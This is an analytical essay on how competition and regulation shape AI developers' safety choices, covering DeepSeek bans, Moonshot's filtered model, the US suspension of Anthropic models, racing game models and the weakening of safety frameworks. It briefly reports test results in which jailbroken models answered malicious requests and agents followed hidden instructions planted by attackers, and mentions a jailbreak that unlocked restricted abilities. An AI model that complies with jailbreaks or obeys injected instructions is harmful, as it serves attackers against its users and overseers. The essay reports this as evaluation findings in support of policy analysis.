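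Virkkunen also responded to developers who warn that AI might wipe out humanity. She said such statements could be marketing, but a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The candour about danger that helps Anthropic recruit in San Francisco can become an argument in Brussels against letting the company sell there.

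Firms that comply early also risk having the deadline moved. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that both dates are now fixed. A maker of hiring software that prepared for the original deadline must wait sixteen more months before its competitors have to bear the same costs. Until then, early compliance helps it win sales only if employers prefer a compliant product.

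### Conduct and nationality

All of this depends on foreign buyers and regulators judging a developer by what it does, but they may judge it by its country instead. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model became famous in January 2025, is a useful case because governments gave different reasons for restricting it.

| Government | What it did in 2025 | Main reason | Could DeepSeek remove the reason? |
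|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Halted new downloads in February, allowed them again in April | The app broke privacy law | Yes, and it changed its privacy policy |
| Italy | Ordered DeepSeek in January to stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek had not explained how it used the data and said EU law did not apply to it | Yes, by complying |
| Australia | Banned it from government devices in February | National security | Hardly |
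| Czech Republic | Banned it from public administration in July | Chinese authorities could oblige DeepSeek to cooperate | No, while it remains a Chinese company |

South Korea treated DeepSeek much as Indonesia and Malaysia later treated Grok, reopening the market once the company had promised to do better. Australia and the Czech Republic banned DeepSeek because of who could give the company orders, which good conduct cannot change. Their bans covered only government use, so private citizens could still download the app. The objection to DeepSeek's nationality was therefore firmest when the customer was the state, while the company's conduct could still determine its access to the consumer market.

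The US government has both restricted and tested Chinese models. In autumn 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hidden instructions an attacker had planted to divert them from their task.

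The examiner was hardly neutral, and the commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone who doubted the results could repeat the tests. The tests also measure something developers can fix, so a Chinese developer that trained its model to resist jailbreaks would score better, regardless of what people thought of the Chinese government.

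The center also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models did so about four times as often as the American ones. Chinese rules require public chatbots to follow the official line, so a Chinese developer cannot fully correct this without breaking the law at home.

The public's trust also depends on which government is regulating AI. When the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. The question was about governments, and someone who distrusts the US government may still use ChatGPT every day. Still, the answers suggest American developers start with less of an advantage abroad than they might suppose. They also give developers everywhere a reason to comply visibly with European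 rules, because they then gain some of the trust that people have in the EU.

Businesses often pay less attention to where an AI model comes from than their governments would like. Hodge (2026), in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, describes regulators' worry that companies are unwittingly taking on serious risks by adopting cheap Chinese tools or open-source software that relies on Chinese models. A buyer who doesn't know that a model is Chinese won't avoid it for that reason or favor an American rival for its careful work.

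China has the same fear about American AI. In September 2026 its internet regulator sent officials to question staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot over Anthropic's accusation that the two companies had passed customers' conversations to Claude. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reports that Beijing feared the traffic had exposed military, police and corporate information to the United States. Anthropic's safety reputation did not reassure Chinese officials, who objected to an American company holding the data. In any case, Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve companies that are majority-owned from China.

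### Why Moonshot made its model worse at hacking

In October 2026 Moonshot, a Beijing developer, removed material about cyberattacks, including trial-and-error exercises, from the training of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming. This looks like a direct attempt to earn trust through conduct. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

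The filtered model therefore fails about twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one. It is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement by filtering.

Moonshot's stated reason was that it did not want its published models to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This wording promises that Moonshot won't publish the most dangerous open model, but it can still publish one as dangerous as what others have released, and the limit rises whenever a competitor publishes something stronger.

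Export controls may have been another motive. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Anyone abroad can download an open-weight model, so a company might reasonably fear that publishing one would count as an export. But Moonshot must have chosen its training data well before the proposal appeared. The proposal can explain that choice only if Moonshot knew it was coming, which is possible for a large Chinese company.

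Removing the hacking material from the training data was a sensible precaution for a developer that cannot recall its model, because every copy lacks that training. A user can remove a model's refusals with a little retraining, but teaching it to attack software would mean training it on hacking material, which takes more work and skill.

Few customers have an obvious reason to pay for the filter. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, but the filter makes the model slightly worse for those customers. It mostly protects people other than these customers, and outsiders cannot easily check how much ability the company removed, because it published only the filtered version. The filter also does not address Australia's and the Czech Republic's objection to DeepSeek, or the allegation about customer conversations.

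Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on November 4, led all open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis on December 3. The model's general ability is enough to explain this lead, but the result does show that a developer can remove dangerous knowledge from a model and stay ahead of its open-weight rivals.

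### When the home government closes the market

A developer's nationality can also affect foreign customers' access to its models, as American developers saw in June 2026. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just launched. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, as Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports.

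The government acted on national security grounds after a company it trusted found a jailbreak. The government said the jailbreak unlocked Mythos-level abilities in Fable. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. If that was true, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access over a fault that competitors' models shared.

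Anthropic's candour may have contributed to the government's reaction. The company had said publicly that Mythos was unusually good at breaking into software, and had held it back for months for that reason. Officials who believed the warning had good grounds to treat a hole in the public version as an emergency. An equally capable model released without comment would have given them less cause for alarm, at least until someone tested it. But the government was reacting to ability as well as to Anthropic's warnings, since it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

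The Commerce Department ended the restrictions in stages. In late June it let Anthropic restore Mythos for around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On June 30, eighteen days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak by then. The company also promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity involving them. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

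Anthropic's safety work probably helped it to regain the market quickly, because it had people who could fix the fault and explain the repair to officials. But the settlement also has a drawback abroad, because foreign companies now know that Anthropic has agreed to tell the US government about malicious use of its models, and that the government can cut off foreigners at short notice. Washington regards these terms as safeguards, but a customer in Paris or Jakarta may have concerns closer to those the Czech government had about DeepSeek, even though Anthropic's promise is public and limited to misuse.

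A software company in Berlin that had built its product on Fable that month would have lost access to it for more than two weeks. The company could protect itself by keeping a second model ready, ideally one on its own servers that no government can switch off, and the best models of that kind are Chinese.

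## When a faster rival wins

A customer that keeps a second AI supplier ready can also switch for ordinary reasons, such as a rival's newer model. A developer that spends two extra months on testing gives its competitors two months to win that customer over. How much the delay hurts the developer depends on what its competitors do, and they also have to decide how long to test.

### A game for two firms

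Suppose two firms sell similar AI models and would normally split sales of 100 equally. Each chooses to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. Being careful costs a firm 10. A fast firm avoids that cost but expects to lose 20 to accidents, including lawsuits, repairs and customers who leave. If only one firm is fast, it reaches the market first and takes 30 in sales from the other. The careful firm then wins back an amount g through its reputation for safety.

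With a weak reputation (g = 5), a careful firm with a fast rival earns 50 − 30 + 5 − 10 = 15, and the rival earns 50 + 30 − 5 − 20 = 55. The table gives a firm's earnings in every case, for both a weak reputation and a strong one (g = 25).

| The firm's choice | g = 5, rival careful | g = 5, rival fast | g = 25, rival careful | g = 25, rival fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 15 | 40 | 35 |
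| Fast | 55 | 30 | 35 | 30 |

With the weak reputation, a firm earns more by being fast whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore race and earn 30 each, though they would earn 40 each if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the reputation is strong, being careful earns more whatever the rival does, so neither firm races.

Speed brings a firm the captured sales, a, and saves the cost of care, c. Care brings the sales won back, g, and avoids the accident losses, P. So care is the better choice when

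**g + P > a + c**

Here a + c is 40 and P is 20, so the reputation must win back more than 20 of the 30 in sales that speed would capture. That would be difficult, since most customer evidence suggests that buyers pay little for care they cannot see. Anthropic's growth slowed when rivals had better models, even though its safety ratings held up, which also suggests that a is large.

A foreign rival may face weaker courts and regulators. Suppose it expects accident losses of only 5, while the home firm still expects 20 and g is 25. The foreign firm earns 50 by being fast and 40 by being careful, so it races. The home firm then earns 35 by being careful, well behind its rival. Being careful is still its better choice, because it would earn only 30 if it raced too.

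P includes only what an accident costs the firm that caused it. Suppose each fast firm's accidents also cost its rival 10, because customers blame the whole industry. Two racing firms would then earn 20 each instead of 30, so they would gain twice as much by both being careful. But neither would gain any more than before by being careful alone, because that would not prevent the losses its rival causes.

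The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster. A higher estimate corresponds to a higher P in the game above. If a firm expects to lose more than 35 from its own accidents, care is its better choice even with the weak reputation.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed the general form of this game in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three worked at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean that firms keep up an acceptable level of care while still competing on everything else. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is a firm's trust that its rival will be careful too. The other four are the payoffs in the table. Firms cooperate more readily when they earn more from shared care (40 in the example with the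 weak reputation), lose less by being careful alone (15), gain less by being fast alone (55), and earn less when everyone races (30).

A safety reputation that raises g from 5 to 25 increases the lone careful firm's payoff from 15 to 35 and reduces the lone fast firm's from 55 to 35. Legal liability changes P instead. If expected accident losses rise from 20 to 40, the lone fast firm's payoff also falls to 35, and two racing firms earn only 10 each.

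Trust between rivals makes no difference in the simple game, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rival does. It matters if the market grows when both firms are careful. Suppose some hospitals and banks will buy AI only once every major developer is careful, which would add 20 to each firm's sales. With the weak reputation, a firm would earn 60 by matching a careful rival and 55 by undercutting it, so cooperation is stable. Against a fast rival, it would still earn 15 by being careful and 30 by racing. The firm would therefore expect to earn more by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to be careful too. Outside evaluators could help a developer by convincing its competitors that it is careful, even if customers never read their reports.

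Drug companies also gain from being early to market, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and buyers had made drug makers bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected the same pressures to be weaker in AI.

They assume that being first is worth at least a moderate amount, but admit this may be wrong. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and see what customers want, and some studies of other industries find that latecomers often do better. If moving faster brought in only 10 in sales instead of 30, being careful would be the better choice even with the weak reputation.

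They also warn that treating the contest as a game played once is too pessimistic, because real firms meet again and can punish each other. Suppose both firms start out careful, and each will race forever once it discovers that the other has raced. With the weak reputation, a firm that secretly races earns 55 a year instead of 40 until its rival finds out, and 30 a year after that. At 10% interest, cheating is unprofitable if the rival finds out within five years. If a new technology also has a one-in-five chance each year of making both firms' products worthless, the rival must find out within one year for cheating to be unprofitable. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress in AI would make the contest more like a game played once.

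### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

In the two-firm game, each firm knows how much its accidents will cost. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) instead studies firms that do not know whether their models are safe. Each of two firms can release its model now or test it and decide later. A release reveals whether the model is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The two models may have the same flaws, because developers build them in similar ways. A firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market.

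A hypothetical example shows how this leads to a race. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that both models have the same serious flaw. A safe model earns its owner 10 in each of two periods, while a flawed one costs 50 in liability before the firm withdraws it. Releasing immediately therefore loses an average of 2 in the first period. A firm that waits can run tests that are certain to find the flaw. If both firms wait, each has a four-in-five chance of earning 10 in the second period, so each expects to earn 8.

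But a firm that goes first alone gets 16 of the 20 in second-period profit, and the latecomer gets 4. The first firm expects 0.8 × 16 − 2 = 10.8, which is more than the 8 it expects if both wait, so it rushes. The other firm then expects 3.2 if it waits and 6 if it rushes too, so it also rushes. Each firm expects 6 instead of 8, and the public is exposed to a flaw that the tests would have caught.

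Choi and colleagues find that such a race is more likely when the first mover's advantage is larger, when the two models are more alike, and when developers consider the models probably safe. As the chance of a flaw rises, firms first become too reluctant to release, and at high risk no firm releases early, whether or not they compete. In some cases each firm would have waited if it had expected the other to wait, and Choi and colleagues attribute these races to fear of missing out.

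Firms can also wait too long. Suppose tests reveal nothing, and the first mover gets 11 of the second-period profit while the other firm gets 9. One firm's release then shows the other whether the shared flaw exists. The first mover expects 6.8 and the firm that waits expects 7.2, so each hopes the other will go first. A developer that delays for this reason looks careful, but it is relying on its rival's customers to find out whether the flaw exists.

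Both results depend on the assumption that a firm can end the harm from an unsafe model by withdrawing it. That assumption is reasonable for Anthropic, which switched off Fable and Mythos in June, but not for developers that publish open-weight models, whose early releases are much riskier for everyone else.

### More competitors, less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental work. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. Spreading the same total resources over more firms leads each to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

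Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is an extreme case of the two-firm game with shared accident losses.

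The result assumes that a dollar spent on safety cannot also make a firm faster. This is sometimes false, since human feedback training began as safety research and made chatbots more useful. The result also assumes that the big prize goes to whoever is first. A developer selling to hospitals next year has more to gain from care than one that expects a single winner to take everything.

The number of competitors also matters in the model in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint that Qi calls preliminary. In this model, a product improves the longer a firm works on it, but with diminishing returns, and the first firm to release wins most of the market. Each firm wants to release just before the other, so both release far too early. The table uses Qi's formulas with an interest rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Qi reports the release times in the first and third rows, and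 the other two follow from the same formulas.

| Competition | Release time | Share of maximum quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 91% |
| One rival, first firm gets 55% of the market | 1.05 | 65% |
| One rival, first firm gets 70% | 0.38 | 32% |
| Two rivals, first firm gets 70% | 0.17 | 16% |

Adding a second rival has such a large effect partly because Qi assumes that the first firm always gets 70%, however many rivals it has, and that the latecomers split the rest. If new entrants also reduced the first firm's share, the effect would be smaller.

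A more serious problem with the model is that Qi treats quality and safety as the same thing, so a better product always does less harm. This fits a chatbot that does harm by giving wrong answers, but not Mythos, because more months of development would have made it better at hacking unless Anthropic spent them on safeguards.

### Promises that rivals can check

Qi also studies what happens if firms first announce the earliest date they will release. If the announcements are nonbinding, firms ignore them and release as early as before. If rivals can see and punish a broken promise, both firms can wait almost until the date that is best for society. In Qi's numerical example, credible promises recover nearly all the benefit that perfect regulation would bring.

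Qi gets this result by assuming that firms cannot release before the date they promised. The model therefore shows what a binding promise is worth but not how to make one binding. Making one binding is hard because no court enforces a safety framework and a developer can rewrite its own. Qi finds that promises are easier to sustain when firms are patient and when being first is worth less.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if a single firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The careful firm benefits from its reputation even if no customer cares about safety, because that reputation makes the race less intense. But the benefit depends on rivals believing the firm and also wanting to avoid a catastrophe.

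### Holding Claude back in 2022

Anthropic held back its first Claude for more testing in the summer of 2022 without making a public promise that OpenAI could match. By the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

The delay seems to have hurt Anthropic most with consumers, who still know ChatGPT better. It did less lasting damage with businesses, which were mostly still deciding what to buy and later made Anthropic a leader. In the game's terms, a was large in the consumer market and small in the business market. Anthropic may even have gained something by waiting, because OpenAI's launch showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. Nobody can say how Claude would have done if it had come first, so the episode doesn't show how much Anthropic lost by being careful.

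### Loosening the rules because of rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic would no longer promise to stop while other developers continued. Its new framework turned some safeguards into what it calls "industry-wide recommendations". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, these are steps that Anthropic thinks would keep risk low if every developer took them. The framework also includes a roadmap of goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding.

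Anthropic's reason was that stopping alone would let other developers take the lead. Kaplan, quoted by Qi, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone". This argument is about public safety, not Anthropic's profits, and it can be right. If a rival already sells a model that helps people write malicious software, holding back an equally capable one protects almost nobody. The argument fails when a developer is well ahead, as Anthropic was with Mythos, which it held back that same spring. Both decisions fit a rule of delaying what nobody else has but not what others already sell.

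Critics point to Anthropic's fundraising. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company dropped its promise in the same month that it raised $30 billion. Qi calls the change direct confirmation that voluntary promises collapse under competition. That claim is too strong, because a single case cannot confirm a theory and the decision on Mythos is evidence against this one.

OpenAI had written a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

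Clauses like this can either support cooperation or undermine it. In the repeated game, two firms stayed careful because each would have raced if the other did, and a competitor clause makes that threat public. But the threat works only if the firm that provokes it stands to lose something. With a dozen developers in several countries, the least careful one may not mind if the others relax, and its behavior then gives every firm with a clause an excuse to do so. The Future of Life Institute gave three developers failing grades on safety in the summer of 2026, so a firm could easily find a less careful rival to cite.

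A firm confident of a strong safety reputation would also have little commercial use for such a clause. In the game with g at 25, a careful firm facing a fast rival earns 35 and would earn 30 if it raced. A developer that relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's is either making Kaplan's argument about futility or admitting that its customers value the newest model more than its reputation for safety.

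### Asking everyone to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI developers set up a coordinated, verifiable way to pause, in case AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Claude already wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would require well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called such a pause an extremely complex form of arms control.

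The next month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing down (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The two-firm game explains why people would sign this and then go back to work. With a weak reputation, both firms race and earn 30 each. If a law forced both to be careful, each would earn 40. A firm that cared only about money would lobby for that law and keep racing until it passed. Bueno de Mesquita similarly said of his own model that firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. So calling for regulation while racing is not hypocritical, but it doesn't prove good intentions either.

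In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wanted evaluators inside every leading developer, then an agreement among developers in democratic countries, with a waiver from competition law to make it legal, and then talks with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

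Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A pause that keeps everyone where they are benefits the leader most, so a leader's call for one needs more scrutiny than the same call from a firm that is behind. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already noted that Anthropic's June proposal came days after the company reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

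A national law would not solve the problem of foreign rivals. In the game with the weak reputation, an American firm that must be careful earns 15 against a fast Chinese firm, half of what it would earn by racing. This is presumably one reason Amodei wants tighter limits on China's access to chips as well as talks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* discusses his plan alongside a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might do more good than export controls.

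Even countries willing to make an agreement would have trouble checking that others were complying with it. According to the same column, the 1963 test ban treaty outlawed nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering users' questions.

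### Six weeks

On November 30 Anthropic took a small step on its own, delaying the first large training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It is substantial compared with the best closed models' lead over open ones, since six weeks is more than a third of the roughly four months estimated by Epoch AI, a research group cited by Yeni Şafak.

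UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the delay to strengthen its security and its models' alignment. Dozens of engineers who worked on making models more capable had already moved to safety and security teams, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. He also said voluntary steps were not enough and only a law could make everyone comply. Within hours, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

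Anthropic also adopted a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Qi warns that compulsory waiting periods can backfire, because firms rush to finish their models so that the wait starts sooner. But that result applies to a wait before public release during which the firm may not improve the model. Amodei's rule would limit how developers use a finished model internally, so the danger is smaller.

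Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical of Anthropic's training delay. No outsider saw the original November date, none will see the training start, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The products that bring in money came out on schedule, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing. The prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk, and after the listing the company presented the delay as leadership. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have been unrelated to the delay, but it is hard to argue investors were alarmed.

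The strongest complaint is that rivals cannot check the promise, because in Qi's model a promise that rivals cannot verify changes nothing. Anthropic could easily answer part of this complaint. METR's staff inside the company could confirm when the training run was due to start and when it did. They could also say whether anyone used a new model for forbidden work during the 14 days, although Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. Confirming the delay would not force OpenAI to do anything, but it would let OpenAI believe the promise.

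## Whether rivals copy the leader, and what copying does to the advantage

If OpenAI believed Anthropic's promise to delay its training run and delayed its own in response, the public would get some of the slowdown Anthropic asks for, but Anthropic would no longer look more careful than OpenAI. A race to the top succeeds only when rivals match the leader's safety efforts, which ends the leader's advantage.

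How serious this conflict is depends on when rivals copy the practice. Suppose a safety practice costs a firm 10 a year and brings in 25 a year from customers who leave less careful rivals. Once the rivals adopt the practice too, those customers see no difference and the firm loses the 25. It still pays the 10, because dropping the practice would now make it look worse than everyone else. The table shows what the practice is worth today to the firm that started it, at 10% interest, compared with an industry in which no firm adopts it.

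| Years before rivals copy | Value to the leader if it bears the whole cost | Share of the later cost it must recover through higher prices to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −85 | 85% |
| 3 | −42 | 50% |
| 6 | +10 | None |

Whether the leader can raise its prices depends on how many rivals copy it. If every supplier spends the 10 on precautions, they can all charge more because customers have no cheaper alternative. The leader does worst when its closest rivals copy it but a few cheap suppliers don't, because it no longer stands out and still can't charge more. Anthropic could easily end up in this position, with OpenAI and Google matching its precautions while Chinese open-weight models hold prices down.

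A leader does better if its practices are hard to copy. A rival's lawyers can write a safety framework in weeks, but a firm needs years to build a record of publishing bad news about itself, or a staff who would resign over a skipped test. The leader can also keep adding new practices before rivals copy the old ones. That helps only if the old ones become cheaper with use, since otherwise the firm pays more and more for practices that no longer win it customers.

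A law requiring a safety practice can help the leader even if rivals copy the practice immediately, because every supplier in that market, including foreign ones, must then pay for it. The leader has already paid to set the practice up, so complying costs it less than the others. Careful firms therefore have a commercial reason to lobby for such rules, which also gives rivals a reason to distrust the lobbying. But a law doesn't cover sales outside its market, so a Californian rule doesn't raise the price of a Chinese model in Brazil.

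### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of copying in AI. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, says that these commitments drew on the frameworks of the three early developers.

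Anthropic's example was one of several reasons rivals published safety frameworks. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea that autumn. OpenAI might have written its framework without Anthropic's example. Still, two years after Anthropic's first version, the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both required large developers to have a framework, so Amodei was broadly right that the example turned into law.

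Rivals mostly copied the parts of safety frameworks that were easy to write. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, last with 8%. The median was 18%. Ten of the twelve earned at least half marks for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made some progress on that point by embedding evaluators.

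A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so even Anthropic could have raised its score considerably by copying others. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest scores on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to deliver. Their scores measure what companies wrote down, so they don't show whether G42 is more careful than Google.

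Exceptions to safety commitments have spread too. The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify releasing a model by comparing the danger it adds with what competitors already offer, which the second version did not. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several promises between February and August 2025. Anthropic's framework already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, so rivals may have copied the leader's exception along with its precautions.

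### How well signatories have kept their word

Many companies that signed the Seoul promises did not publish a safety framework, which was the easiest promise to keep. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025, three months after the deadline. Twenty companies had signed by then. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that had published nothing, including all three Chinese ones, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Seventeen Chinese developers had meanwhile made similar promises in China.

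The number of developers with a published safety framework was still only twelve in September 2026, when Zhu collected every public version of every framework for the Oxford study *Silent Revision* (2026). Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu then checked whether developers disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions. They did not disclose 64% of the changes that mattered, or 30% if a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure. Developers left out 70% of the weakenings but only 52% of the strengthenings. However, a Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results. Repeated runs of the model mostly agreed with one another, but no second person checked the work.

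Since version 2.2, Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every change to its main framework. This takes very little work, yet no other developer in Zhu's collection had adopted the practice. A firm that mostly loosens its promises has an obvious reason not to, because the marked-up copy would show the loosening. Anthropic doesn't always follow the practice itself. It withdrew the earlier texts of a companion document, so readers can't check the company's account of what it changed.

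An older set of promises had similar results. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

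Some of those zeros are unfair, because a company may protect its models well without saying so, and several signatories mostly use other firms' models. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, so customers and rivals could not tell whether a firm that disclosed nothing was keeping them. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body made up of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, had the six highest scores, so they had at least documented more of their safety work than the other firms.

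### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's experience was worse. In December 1984 a leak from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies feared that the public would blame all of them. Canadian producers started the Responsible Care programme the next year, and by the end of the decade the main American trade association required its members to join. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling products safely and informing their neighbours.

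King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members kept these promises. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government each year, for about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

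Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. The companies that joined also tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their line of business.

King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. Every chemical company benefits when the industry's reputation improves, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Dirty companies gain most from joining, because membership makes them look like the clean ones. The association relied on members to report their own progress and had expelled nobody for falling short. Clean members then had less reason to try, because outsiders could not tell them from the rest.

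Comparing firms that joined with firms that didn't can mislead if the two groups differed from the start. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data up to 2001. They estimated that plants whose owners belonged to the programme emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Neither study covers sudden accidents like Bhopal, which members may have become better at preventing.

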